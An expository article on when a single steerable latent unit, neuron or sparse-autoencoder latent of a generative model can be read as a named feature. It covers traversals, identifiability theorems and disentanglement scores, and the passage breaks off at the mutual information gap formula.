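# Reading a single steerable unit of a generative model as an interpretable feature

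## What a latent unit is and what it means to read one as a feature

A generative model is a machine-learning model trained to produce data, such as images or text, that resemble its training data. As it runs, it computes many internal numbers, and a unit is a place in the model that holds one of them. Anyone with access to the model can "steer" a unit, which means setting or shifting its number by hand, and see how the output changes. Researchers often name a unit after the change they see, such as a "smile" variable that makes generated faces smile or a "sentiment" neuron that turns generated reviews from complaint to praise.

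Such a name is a reading, which is a claim that a unit stands for a particular human-meaningful feature. Readings often start from a few steered outputs, but a short name can combine several claims that need different evidence.

### How the models generate, and where their units lie

A variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image and computes a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate of an internal code. The model then draws a value for each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder turns the resulting list of values back into an image. Each coordinate of the code is a latent variable. Training adjusts both networks to lower a loss with two parts:

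$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded image is from the original. In the other part of the loss, q(z|x) is the distribution over codes z that the encoder computes for the image x, and p(z) is the prior, which the designers choose before training. The prior is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with these values for every image carries no information about the image, so the loss penalizes a latent variable for recording any. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior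 instead of the encoder and decodes it.

The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalizes information in the latent code. With β = 1, the loss is that of the original VAE. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) raised β above 1, on the hypothesis that a stronger penalty pushes the model towards an efficient code. If the data vary in independent ways, such as the position, size and lighting of an object (its factors of variation), an efficient code might give each factor its own latent variable. Researchers call such a code disentangled, and a code that mixes the factors entangled. A higher β often blurs the reconstructions, and past some point the code carries too little information to represent all the factors and mixes them again. The loss has no term for smiles or any other named factor, and without further assumptions the data do not necessarily determine what a given coordinate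 means.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a code drawn at random from a fixed distribution into an image, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The code's coordinates are again latent variables, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so it provides no direct way to find the code of a given photograph. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, point out that the GAN objective does not guide how the generator uses the separate coordinates, and that changing one often has entangled effects.

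Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps with a trained network. The starting noise has roughly as many numbers as the image or a compressed version of it, and a single number is rarely worth naming, so researchers usually interpret units inside the denoising network. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers before the model computes the probabilities of the next token. Language models have no small code that determines the whole text, and their units are also in the layers.

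### Latent variables, neurons, SAE latents and directions

A neuron is one hidden unit in a network's own layers. In language models, the term usually means a unit in the middle of a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network within the layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation (a single number), to the residual stream. A neuron differs from a latent variable in its place in the computation. A VAE's decoder produces its entire output from a short code of latent variables, whereas a neuron works alongside thousands of others.

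Many neurons are hard to name because they look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to, or produce, several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on shared neurons. This explanation led researchers to train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to take the mixture apart. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form, here with the letter a for the SAE's units:

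$$a = \sigma\big(E(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = D a + b$$

The vector v holds the model's activations at some layer. The encoder matrix E and a simple nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero, turn v into a much longer list a. The decoder matrix D and the offset b then rebuild an approximation of v. Some versions give the encoder an offset of its own. Training minimises

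$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1,$$

the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of a, so that only a few entries are active at once. Each entry is an SAE latent. In the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on an image encoder there are 65,536 of them for a layer of 1,024 numbers. To steer with one, an experimenter overwrites its entry with a chosen value, decodes, and passes the result on through the rest of the model. The original model has no such entry: the SAE latent belongs to the second network, and a reading of it is a claim about the first.

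A direction is a weighted mix of units. Every SAE latent has a direction, its column in D, which is what the latent adds to the activations when it is active. Other directions come from labelled examples. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made a "smile vector" by averaging the codes of faces labelled as smiling and subtracting the average code of the rest. Adding the vector to a face's code makes the face smile, but it may do so by shifting every latent variable a little, so the smile isn't evidence that the model has a smile variable. A direction's meaning can also change with the strength at which it is applied. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

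Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Part of the disagreement comes from whether a neuron is judged by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes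 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also argue for studying neurons directly, but still count some as genuinely polysemantic.

### A traversal of a face model

Researchers usually examine a latent variable with a traversal, a row of outputs made by changing that variable in steps while the others stay fixed. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 32 latent variables on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling. To make each row, they encoded a photograph, replaced only one variable's value with a series of values between −3 and 3, and decoded each altered code. Changing one of the variables alters the facial expression, and the paper names this factor "emotion". Someone who sees the mouths spread would probably call it the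 smile variable.

A standard normal distribution yields values between −3 and 3 about 99.7% of the time, so the row stays roughly within the variable's natural range, meaning the values it takes on ordinary inputs without steering. A decoder can also take a value of 10 as input, but it was trained on almost no values that large.

### What the name "smile variable" claims

Calling a latent variable a "smile unit" in the full sense means claiming five things: that the variable tracks smiles, that changing it changes smiles, that changing it affects nothing else, that no other unit has the same role, and that the model uses it when generating smiling faces.

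Testing whether the variable tracks smiles requires encoding many photographs and comparing the values for smiling and unsmiling people. A traversal hardly tests this, because the experimenter, not the encoder, chooses the values. With a GAN, one can only generate images, label them and examine the codes that produced them. A clear difference between the groups can still mislead, because attributes are correlated in the data. By White's counts, about 40% of the men in CelebA smile, compared with about 53% of the others, so a variable that recorded only gender would also differ, on average, between smiling and unsmiling faces.

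The traversal is direct evidence that moving the variable changes smiles, at least for the faces and values tried. Showing that the variable tracks smiles is no substitute for this test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a language-model task in which switching off the SAE latent that a discovery score ranked first barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish", while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

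Side effects are easy to miss in a row of pictures because the viewer is looking for the intended change, such as a smile. In the plain VAE that Higgins and colleagues used for comparison, the variable for emotion also changed hair style, skin colour and identity. They judged their own β-VAE to be free of this problem. *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning* (2020), however, reported that the β-VAE's traversals for gender and smile also changed traits such as hair colour and baldness. Larger steps can reveal more side effects. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) pushed variables up to six standard deviations from the mean and found that the β-VAE's gender variable was mixed with face width at that range. How much this counts against reading the variable as gender is debatable, since ordinary faces almost never have such values.

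Directions have side effects too. White found that removing smiles with the smile vector also made faces look more male, because the men in the data smile less often than the women. When White repeated some of the images to balance smiling and gender and then recomputed the vector, the effect went away.

A traversal of one variable gives no information about the other 31, any of which might also change the mouth. On a set of simple 2D shapes, Higgins and colleagues found two latent variables that jointly encoded rotation, apparently as the cosine and sine of the angle. SAE latents can overlap in the same way. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that when several latents carry the same information, switching off one leaves the others intact. The experiment then understates that latent's importance.

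A remaining question is whether the model relies on the variable when nobody is steering. A VAE's decoder receives only the code, so a smile in the output must come from the code, but it is uncertain how much of the smile comes from this one variable at its ordinary values. The uncertainty is greater in a language model, because information can reach the output by many parallel routes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, warn that steering can push a feature far beyond its natural range, and that such a large edit may trigger later computations that the model does not ordinarily use.

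### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li sort claims about a feature into four kinds. Association means the unit's value separates inputs with a property from inputs without it. Control means editing the unit changes the model's behaviour. Sufficiency means the unit's natural values are enough to produce the behaviour. Use means the model's own computation depends on the unit.

Che and Li turn the last two ideas into numerical tests. Their experiments use language models, but the face model illustrates the difference between the two ideas. We can encode two photographs that are alike except that only one shows a smile. If copying the variable's value from the smiling face's code into the other code produces a smile, the value is sufficient. If copying the value the other way removes the smile, the model was using the variable. The results can disagree. When several units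 carry the same information, removing it from one may change nothing, so a failed removal does not prove that the unit is unused.

The four terms describe only how one unit relates to one behaviour. The everyday name also implies that the unit changes nothing else and that no other unit has the same effect.

| Claim in the name | Term | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks smiles | Association | The unit's values on many labelled inputs, or on data whose true factors are known; measurements made outside the model |
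| Moving it changes smiles | Control | Traversals and other steering; the unit's outgoing weights, which show what it adds |
| It changes nothing else | None of the four | Steering with other attributes measured as well |
| No other unit does the same job | None of the four | The same tests run on all units, singly and in groups |
| The model relies on it | Sufficiency and use | Natural values swapped between matched inputs, or restored after an earlier part of the computation has changed |

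Theory and controls also help evaluate a reading. Theory addresses whether an equally good model could have divided the same data among its variables differently. Training the model repeatedly shows whether this happens in practice. Testing a method on random networks shows whether it produces plausible names even when the network contains nothing learned from training.

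## Theory: when a single coordinate can have a fixed meaning

Two models can generate the same images with the same probabilities and still differ in what each latent variable does. A variable is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one meaning for it. Theorists usually ignore differences in order, sign and scale, since a variable that runs from frown to smile is as easy to read as one that runs from smile to frown. The harder case is a variable that controls smiling in one model and a mixture of smiling and age in another that fits the data just as well.

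### Rectangles with two descriptions

Suppose that a program draws rectangles. For each rectangle it draws two independent numbers, a and b, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it makes the rectangle e<sup>a</sup> units wide and e<sup>b</sup> units high. The factors of variation are log-width and log-height. Now define two other numbers:

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

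The coordinates s and r describe the same rectangles as a and b, but on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Here s measures size, because a + b is the logarithm of the area, and r measures aspect ratio, because a − b is the logarithm of width divided by height.

Sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal, so s and r are normal. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (Var a − Var b)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. A second program could therefore draw s and r independently from the same normal distribution and compute the width and height from them. It would produce the same rectangles with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell which program had drawn a set of rectangles, however large the set.

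Traversing the first program's variable a makes the rectangle wider, while traversing the second program's variable s makes it larger without changing its shape. The names "width" and "size" correctly describe what each variable does in its own program, but neither traversal is evidence about how the rectangles in the data came about. Turning the axes by other angles works equally well. A turn of 20 degrees, for example, gives a variable equal to about 0.94a + 0.34b, which mostly changes the width and slightly changes the height. Someone looking at a short traversal might well call it "width" and miss the change in height.

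The example generalizes to any number of variables. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) states that rotating a vector of independent standard normal variables leaves its distribution unchanged. The usual prior of a VAE is the distribution of such a vector.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of how to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from recordings of several people talking at once. In linear ICA, each observation is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, and rotations are a problem only when sources are Gaussian. If a and b were instead uniform between −1 and 1, the plotted rectangles would fill a square, which would be a diamond on the turned axes. Size and aspect ratio would then depend on each other, because the largest rectangles have both a and b near 1, which leaves r near 0. A method that looks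 for independent coordinates could detect this dependence and recover width and height. Forré shows that non-Gaussian sources in linear ICA are identifiable up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift.

### The impossibility theorem

The decoder of an image model is far from linear. In nonlinear ICA, the function that turns sources into observations can be any smooth invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then no longer enough to identify the sources, because infinitely many different sets of independent sources explain the same data.

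Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the idea to disentanglement. Their theorem concerns any code z with at least two coordinates that are independent and have a probability density. For every such code there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- The new code f(z) has the same distribution as z.
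- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any single coordinate of z changes.

The proof builds f in steps, and its core is the rotation from the rectangle example:

1. Replace each coordinate of z with its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the number that has this percentile in a standard normal distribution. The code is now a vector of independent standard normal variables.
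3. Multiply this vector by an orthogonal matrix (one that only rotates or reflects) in which no entry is zero. The distribution stays the same, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

For step 3, Locatello and colleagues use matrices A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. With two coordinates, if the squared entries of v are about 0.146 and 0.854, this matrix turns log-width and log-height into aspect ratio and the negative of size.

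The new code needs a new decoder, which applies the inverse of f and then runs the old decoder. The two models generate the same images with the same probabilities. If an encoder has one coordinate for each factor in z, its coordinates are mixtures of the factors in f(z). Images alone don't determine which of the two codes a learning method should match. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the theorem holds even with an unlimited supply of images.

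Steps 1 and 2 also show why a non-Gaussian prior does not solve the problem. If widths and heights are uniformly distributed, a rotation changes their joint distribution, but a nonlinear mixture can leave it unchanged, and a flexible decoder can undo the mixture. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that similar results already existed in nonlinear ICA. They describe their main addition as an explicit construction of two codes that are completely entangled with each other.

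They also describe a limit of the theorem. It covers arbitrary generative models, but the processes behind real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Such a method needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, that matches the data. Whether existing methods have biases that work is an empirical question, and they trained more than 12,000 models to study it.

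The theorem still allows for a particular variable in a particular trained model to change smiles and nothing else, and steering can help test whether it does. But the theorem rules out inferring that a model must have found the factors behind the data because it fits the data well.

### Why VAEs often line up with meaningful axes

Traversals of VAEs often show one recognizable change at a time, which is surprising given the theorem. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) makes the puzzle precise by proving that, with the usual prior and no restriction on the encoder's distribution, one can rotate the code and adjust the decoder to compensate without changing the training objective.

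Their explanation is that nearly all implementations take a shortcut, in which the encoder adds random noise to each coordinate independently, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Designers probably chose this form because it is easy to compute, but it gives some choices of axes a lower training loss than others.

The noise damages the reconstruction, so training can lower the reconstruction error by reducing the noise. But the Kullback–Leibler term penalizes this, because its −ln σ² part grows as a coordinate's standard deviation σ shrinks. The penalty in effect limits total precision, so training does best to keep noise low in coordinates that change the image a lot and allow more in coordinates that change it little.

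Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent variables into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

Independent noise in x and y adds an expected squared error of 50σ<sub>x</sub>² + 3σ<sub>y</sub>², where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². We represent the fixed budget by holding the product σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> at 1. The smallest possible error is then 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, with much less noise in x than in y. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, and adjusting the decoder so that it can still produce the same outputs, changes the two coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5. The smallest possible error more than doubles, to 2√(30.5 · 22.5) ≈ 52.4, although the rotated code carries the same information.

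The coefficients are the squared lengths of the decoder matrix's columns, and each column lists how the outputs change when one latent variable increases by 1. Rotating the code keeps the sum of the coefficients at 53 but changes their product. The product is smallest when the columns are orthogonal (at right angles). In this example, making them orthogonal would lower the error slightly further, to about 23.2.

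A nonlinear decoder has such a matrix at every point, called its Jacobian, which describes the effects of small changes in each latent variable. Rolínek and colleagues proved that a simplified form of the noise-related part of the loss is lowest when the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every training example. Locally, around each image, the VAE does something similar to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.

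The simplification assumes that each latent variable is either very precise or switched off. In the paper's tests, the resulting approximation of the Kullback–Leibler term stayed within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training time.

Removing the restriction on the noise directly tests the explanation. When Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder use correlated noise, the average disentanglement score on dSprites, a set of images of simple 2D shapes, fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reports a similar test with a more flexible noise distribution. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, a score for whether each latent variable predicts only one factor fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The two experiments are good evidence that diagonal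 noise matters, but it does not guarantee a disentangled code, since the scores with diagonal noise were still well below 1.

#### When two factors explain equal variance

PCA has no unique answer when the data vary equally in two directions, and the VAE has the same weakness. Suppose the data are the log-width and log-height of each rectangle, with equal spread. The two columns of the decoder matrix are orthogonal and have length 1, however they are rotated. With the noise budget from the example above, the error is 2 whether the coordinates are width and height, size and aspect ratio, or any pair in between. The diagonal noise does not favor any pair, so the one that training reaches can depend on accidents such as the random starting weights.

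When the variances are unequal, the error depends on the choice of axes. If log-width has a standard deviation of 2 and log-height one of 1, the error is 4 for the width and height axes but 5 for axes turned by 45 degrees. If the rectangles instead varied more in size than in aspect ratio, the axes for size and aspect ratio would have the lower error. In images, the relevant variance is in pixel values. A change in lighting alters many more pixels than a slight smile does, however important the smile is to a viewer.

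Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether the success of VAEs depends on such differences in variance. They made small changes to the images in standard datasets that left the factors of variation intact but hid the convenient pattern of variance. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-VAE method did as well as before. The earlier successes thus came partly from a match between the training method and the benchmark images. Someone reading a unit in a VAE trained on ordinary photographs usually doesn't know whether those photographs suit the training method in the same way.

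### Assumptions that fix the axes

Further assumptions about the data or the decoder can restore identifiability. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists several from the literature, including auxiliary variables, restricted classes of functions and sparsity. Each can single out one pair of coordinates in the rectangle example, but that pair may be width and height under one set of facts and size and aspect ratio under another.

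#### Auxiliary labels

An auxiliary variable is extra information attached to each observation, such as a class label, a time segment or an experimental condition. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarizes the central result, which is that if the distribution of the sources differs enough across values of this variable, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. The proofs also assume that the sources are independent of each other given the auxiliary variable.

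Suppose the rectangles come from two workshops. In the first, log-width has variance 4 and log-height has variance 1, and in the second the variances are swapped. Width and height are independent within each workshop, but size and aspect ratio have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second. These correlations cancel in the pooled data but can be detected using the workshop labels. If size and aspect ratio were the independent pair in both workshops, the same method would find them instead.

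Researchers can only partly check the assumption that the factors are independent within each labelled group. They can see the labels and how the groups of images differ, but not the factors themselves. If no model with independent factors fits the groups, that would count against the assumption, but a good fit does not prove it.

#### Sparse changes

Another way to fix a coordinate's meaning is to use pairs of observations that differ in only a few factors, such as two photographs of the same room before and after someone moves a chair. Suppose each pair shows a rectangle before and after it is stretched either sideways or upwards. A code of width and height then changes in one coordinate per pair, while a code of size and aspect ratio changes in both, so a method that looks for the fewest changes would choose width and height. If the pairs differed only in the camera's distance, the same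 method would choose size and aspect ratio, because only size would change.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reviews several such results, along with others that assume a sparse decoder, in which each latent variable affects only a few parts of the output. It also distinguishes the many theorems that assume each factor occupies one coordinate from its own, which identify groups of coordinates. This distinction matters for reading single units because a guarantee that four coordinates together represent a face's pose does not give any one of them a fixed meaning.

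The assumption that changes are sparse is the easiest of these to check when an experimenter makes the pairs, because the experimenter knows what changed. With found data, such as neighbouring video frames, sparsity is a guess, because a person may turn, blink and move into shadow between two frames.

#### Orthogonal effects

With diagonal noise, a VAE's loss is lower when the columns of its decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal. Simon and colleagues make orthogonality part of the definition of a factor, requiring that small changes in different factors always alter the observation in orthogonal directions. They prove that, under some technical requirements, this identifies the factors if either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or every combination of their values is possible, even if they are dependent.

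The original rectangles satisfy neither condition, since both factors are Gaussian and unbounded. If width and height each vary between fixed limits instead, every width can occur with every height, but the largest size occurs with only one aspect ratio. Under the theorem, the preferred pair is therefore width and height. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball's position on a field, described either by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from one point. On a rectangular field, only the two distances along the sides can occur in all combinations. For runners on the bend of a track, that pair would be the distance and angle from the centre of the bend.

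To test the theory, they generated data that satisfied the assumptions and trained 720 normalizing flows, which are generative models made of invertible networks. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without an orthogonality penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Models with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The failures illustrate the impossibility theorem, since the quality of the fit did not distinguish a code that mixed the factors from a correct one.

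Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, although they present it as a challenge to that claim. The impossibility theorem covers arbitrary decoders, most of which they exclude by assumption.

The orthogonality assumption concerns the process that produced the data, so measuring how close the columns of a trained decoder's Jacobian are to orthogonal does not test it. That process might easily violate the assumption. For example, a smile and an open mouth look different to a viewer but change many of the same pixels. The condition on combinations is easier to examine if labels exist, because one can look for combinations that never occur. Simon and colleagues stress that correlation alone is not a problem. High altitude usually comes with low temperature, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

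#### Causal minimality

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) relies on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. It treats an image as a hierarchy of concepts, in which parts such as wheels, a frame and handlebars must fit together for the image to show a bicycle. A model is simple here if the graph connecting its concepts has few links.

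Their main condition requires every lower-level concept to have a distinctive pattern of links to higher-level concepts. For example, wheels would meet it if bicycles and cars both had wheels and shared no other part. The proof uses image captions as auxiliary labels to identify the most abstract concepts, then uses each identified level to identify the one below. Without such a pattern, identification can fail. If knights and horses always appear together in the data, a model learns them as one concept, and only images of one without the other can separate them.

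In practice, Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the image generator Stable Diffusion at three stages of its denoising and linked their latents with a causal discovery algorithm. The SAEs limit how many latents are active at once, which only approximates the theorem's limit on links between concepts. The theorem also compares the learned number of links with the true number, which is unknown. With too little sparsity the graphs became dense and hard to interpret, and with too much they no longer explained the image. Readability therefore helped decide which level of sparsity looked right, so it is weaker evidence that the resulting concepts are the true ones.

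A reader can find some cases like the knight and the horse by counting how often named things appear together in captions. But the full condition concerns a graph of hidden concepts, so checking it would require already knowing those concepts.

#### Assumptions that are nearly true

Real data rarely satisfy such assumptions exactly. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies one way they fail. Some theorems assume that different parts of an observation are independent once the latent variables are known. In a chest X-ray, the latent variable might be the state of a patient's lung cancer. But how deeply the patient has breathed in, which the disease may influence, also affects many parts of the image, so those parts stay related even among patients whose cancer is in the same state.

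Li and colleagues prove that identification can still hold under small violations of the assumption, and that under larger violations the error stays below a bound that grows with the violation. This bound applies to the code as a whole. For single coordinates they prove only an exact result, which also assumes independent latent variables and sparse effects, and they leave an approximate version to future work.

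### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Two results from 2026 show how much one can recover under weaker assumptions, and both leave rotation as the main remaining uncertainty. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which the distribution of the latent variables is itself unknown and must be learned. Their observations are yes-or-no variables, such as the answers to exam questions. The probability that answer j is "yes" depends on a weighted sum of hidden abilities z:

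$$P(X_j = 1 \mid z) = f(\beta_j + \alpha_j^{\top} z)$$

The weights α<sub>j</sub> set how much each ability matters for question j, β<sub>j</sub> sets how likely a "yes" is overall, and f is a known increasing function. Cui and Xu prove that exact identification fails for almost every choice of weights, because changing the distribution of abilities can offset a slight change in the weights and leave the probabilities of the answers exactly the same. Fixing the mean, variance and any finite number of further moments of the distribution does not prevent this.

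The ambiguity is small when there are many questions. With p questions, it is at most a constant times exp(−c(log p)²), which shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. But Cui and Xu measure the ambiguity in a way that ignores rotations. An exam might therefore determine the weights almost perfectly, up to a rotation, and still not determine whether the two hidden variables are algebra and geometry or general ability and a leaning towards one subject. Statisticians often choose the rotation that gives the simplest pattern of weights, so the resulting variables are easy to name partly because they were selected to be. The model is also much simpler than a deep decoder, so this rate may not hold for image generators.

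*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same result, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the actual factors behind the data, again up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. For example, a workshop might set the width and height of each metal plate separately but tend to make wide plates tall as well. The plates would vary most in size, so VAEs could consistently learn size and aspect ratio instead of the width and height that the workshop sets.

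Roeder and colleagues proved a statistical guarantee for language models in 2021. In an idealized setting with unlimited data and perfect training, the representations just before the output agree between runs up to a linear transformation. A linear transformation can stretch and mix coordinates, so this guarantee gives no single coordinate a fixed meaning.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers and to autoencoders. If the model's outputs are the same in every run, and the part of the network after the chosen layer nearly preserves distances, then the representations at that layer differ between runs only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error. Linear ICA can then remove most of the rotation if the representations have non-Gaussian structure.

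In two pairs of separately trained models, the representations matched more closely in their overall arrangement than in their individual coordinates. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best one-to-one pairing of coordinates left an average error of 0.219, as a fraction of the width of the representation space. The best rotation lowered the error to 0.150. Independent component analysis (ICA), which did not use the correspondence between the two models, lowered it to 0.202, a quarter of the rotation's improvement. For two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, ICA achieved nearly 60% of the rotation's improvement.

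Showing that coordinates match the true factors takes stronger assumptions than showing that they agree. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires independent, non-Gaussian factors, a model that reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and a data-generating process that nearly preserves distances, so that equal changes in a factor cause roughly equal changes in the image. A white square moving across a black background fits the distance condition because each step changes the same number of pixels. A growing square fits it less well because each step changes more pixels than the one before.

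Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but Nelson and colleagues concede that the distance condition is difficult to test even for a trained network. For the process behind real data, the test would need factors that nobody can observe. For indirect evidence, they trained classifiers on microscope images of cells to detect whether scientists had switched off a particular gene. For the gene *MTOR*, the classifiers scored 0.705 with coordinates from ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rotation preserves all the information, so the difference must come from the choice of axes. The ICA axes were more useful for this task, but this doesn't show that each one matches a biological factor.

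Researchers can test for statistical identifiability by retraining the model, and the same test applies to sparse autoencoders. Testing structural identifiability directly requires knowing the true factors, which researchers usually know only for images they generated themselves.

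## Experiments on data whose true factors are known

Researchers who want to score a reading often make the images themselves, because photographs do not come with a list of the factors behind them. A program draws an image for every combination of factor values and stores the values with the image. dSprites, a set of simple 2D shapes, combines 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each of the two axes, which gives 737,280 images. Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, varies object size, wall color and azimuth (horizontal viewing angle), among other factors.

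The model trains on the images alone. Researchers then encode some images and compare each latent variable with the stored factor values. If a variable seems to control horizontal position in a traversal, they can check whether it tracks only that factor among those listed.

### InfoGAN and β-VAE

The generator of an ordinary GAN is free to ignore any coordinate of its code. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, set aside a few coordinates and trained an extra network to guess their values from the finished image. The generator's objective included the success of these guesses, which raises the mutual information between the chosen coordinates and the image. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

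$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables between −1 and 1. Changing the ten-valued variable usually changed the digit. When they matched each value to a digit and used the variable as a classifier, its error rate was 5%. One continuous variable tilted the digits and the other changed their width. In an ordinary GAN trained for comparison, varying the ten-valued variable produced changes with no clear meaning.

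The 5% error rate was measured against known labels, but the evidence for tilt and width is a set of traversals. In these, the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness. Chen and colleagues saw this as a strength because it kept the digits looking natural, but it is evidence against interpreting the variable as changing only width. The choice of ten values also relied on knowing that there are ten digits. The added objective requires only that the variables be recoverable from the image, and two variables that each mixed tilt and width could meet that requirement equally well.

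β-VAE came with a score. Researchers pick a factor at random and encode pairs of images that share its value while the other factors vary. A latent variable that follows the shared factor should differ little within each pair. They average the differences for every variable, and a linear classifier has to identify the shared factor from these averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Since the classifier can combine several variables, a high score does not require that each factor have its own.

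Researchers still have to choose the weight β. Higgins and colleagues suggest searching for a good value with weakly labelled data or, without labels, by looking at the results. Looking at the results also relies on human knowledge, because a person who keeps the model with the most readable traversals is using their own idea of what the factors are.

### The mutual information gap and the DCI score

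Two later scores, both from 2018, are still in use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, includes both of them.

The mutual information gap (MIG) looks at one factor at a time. One computes the mutual information between the factor y and each latent variable, and takes the highest value, I<sub>1</sub>, and the second highest, I<sub>2</sub>:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{I_1 - I_2}{H(y)}$$

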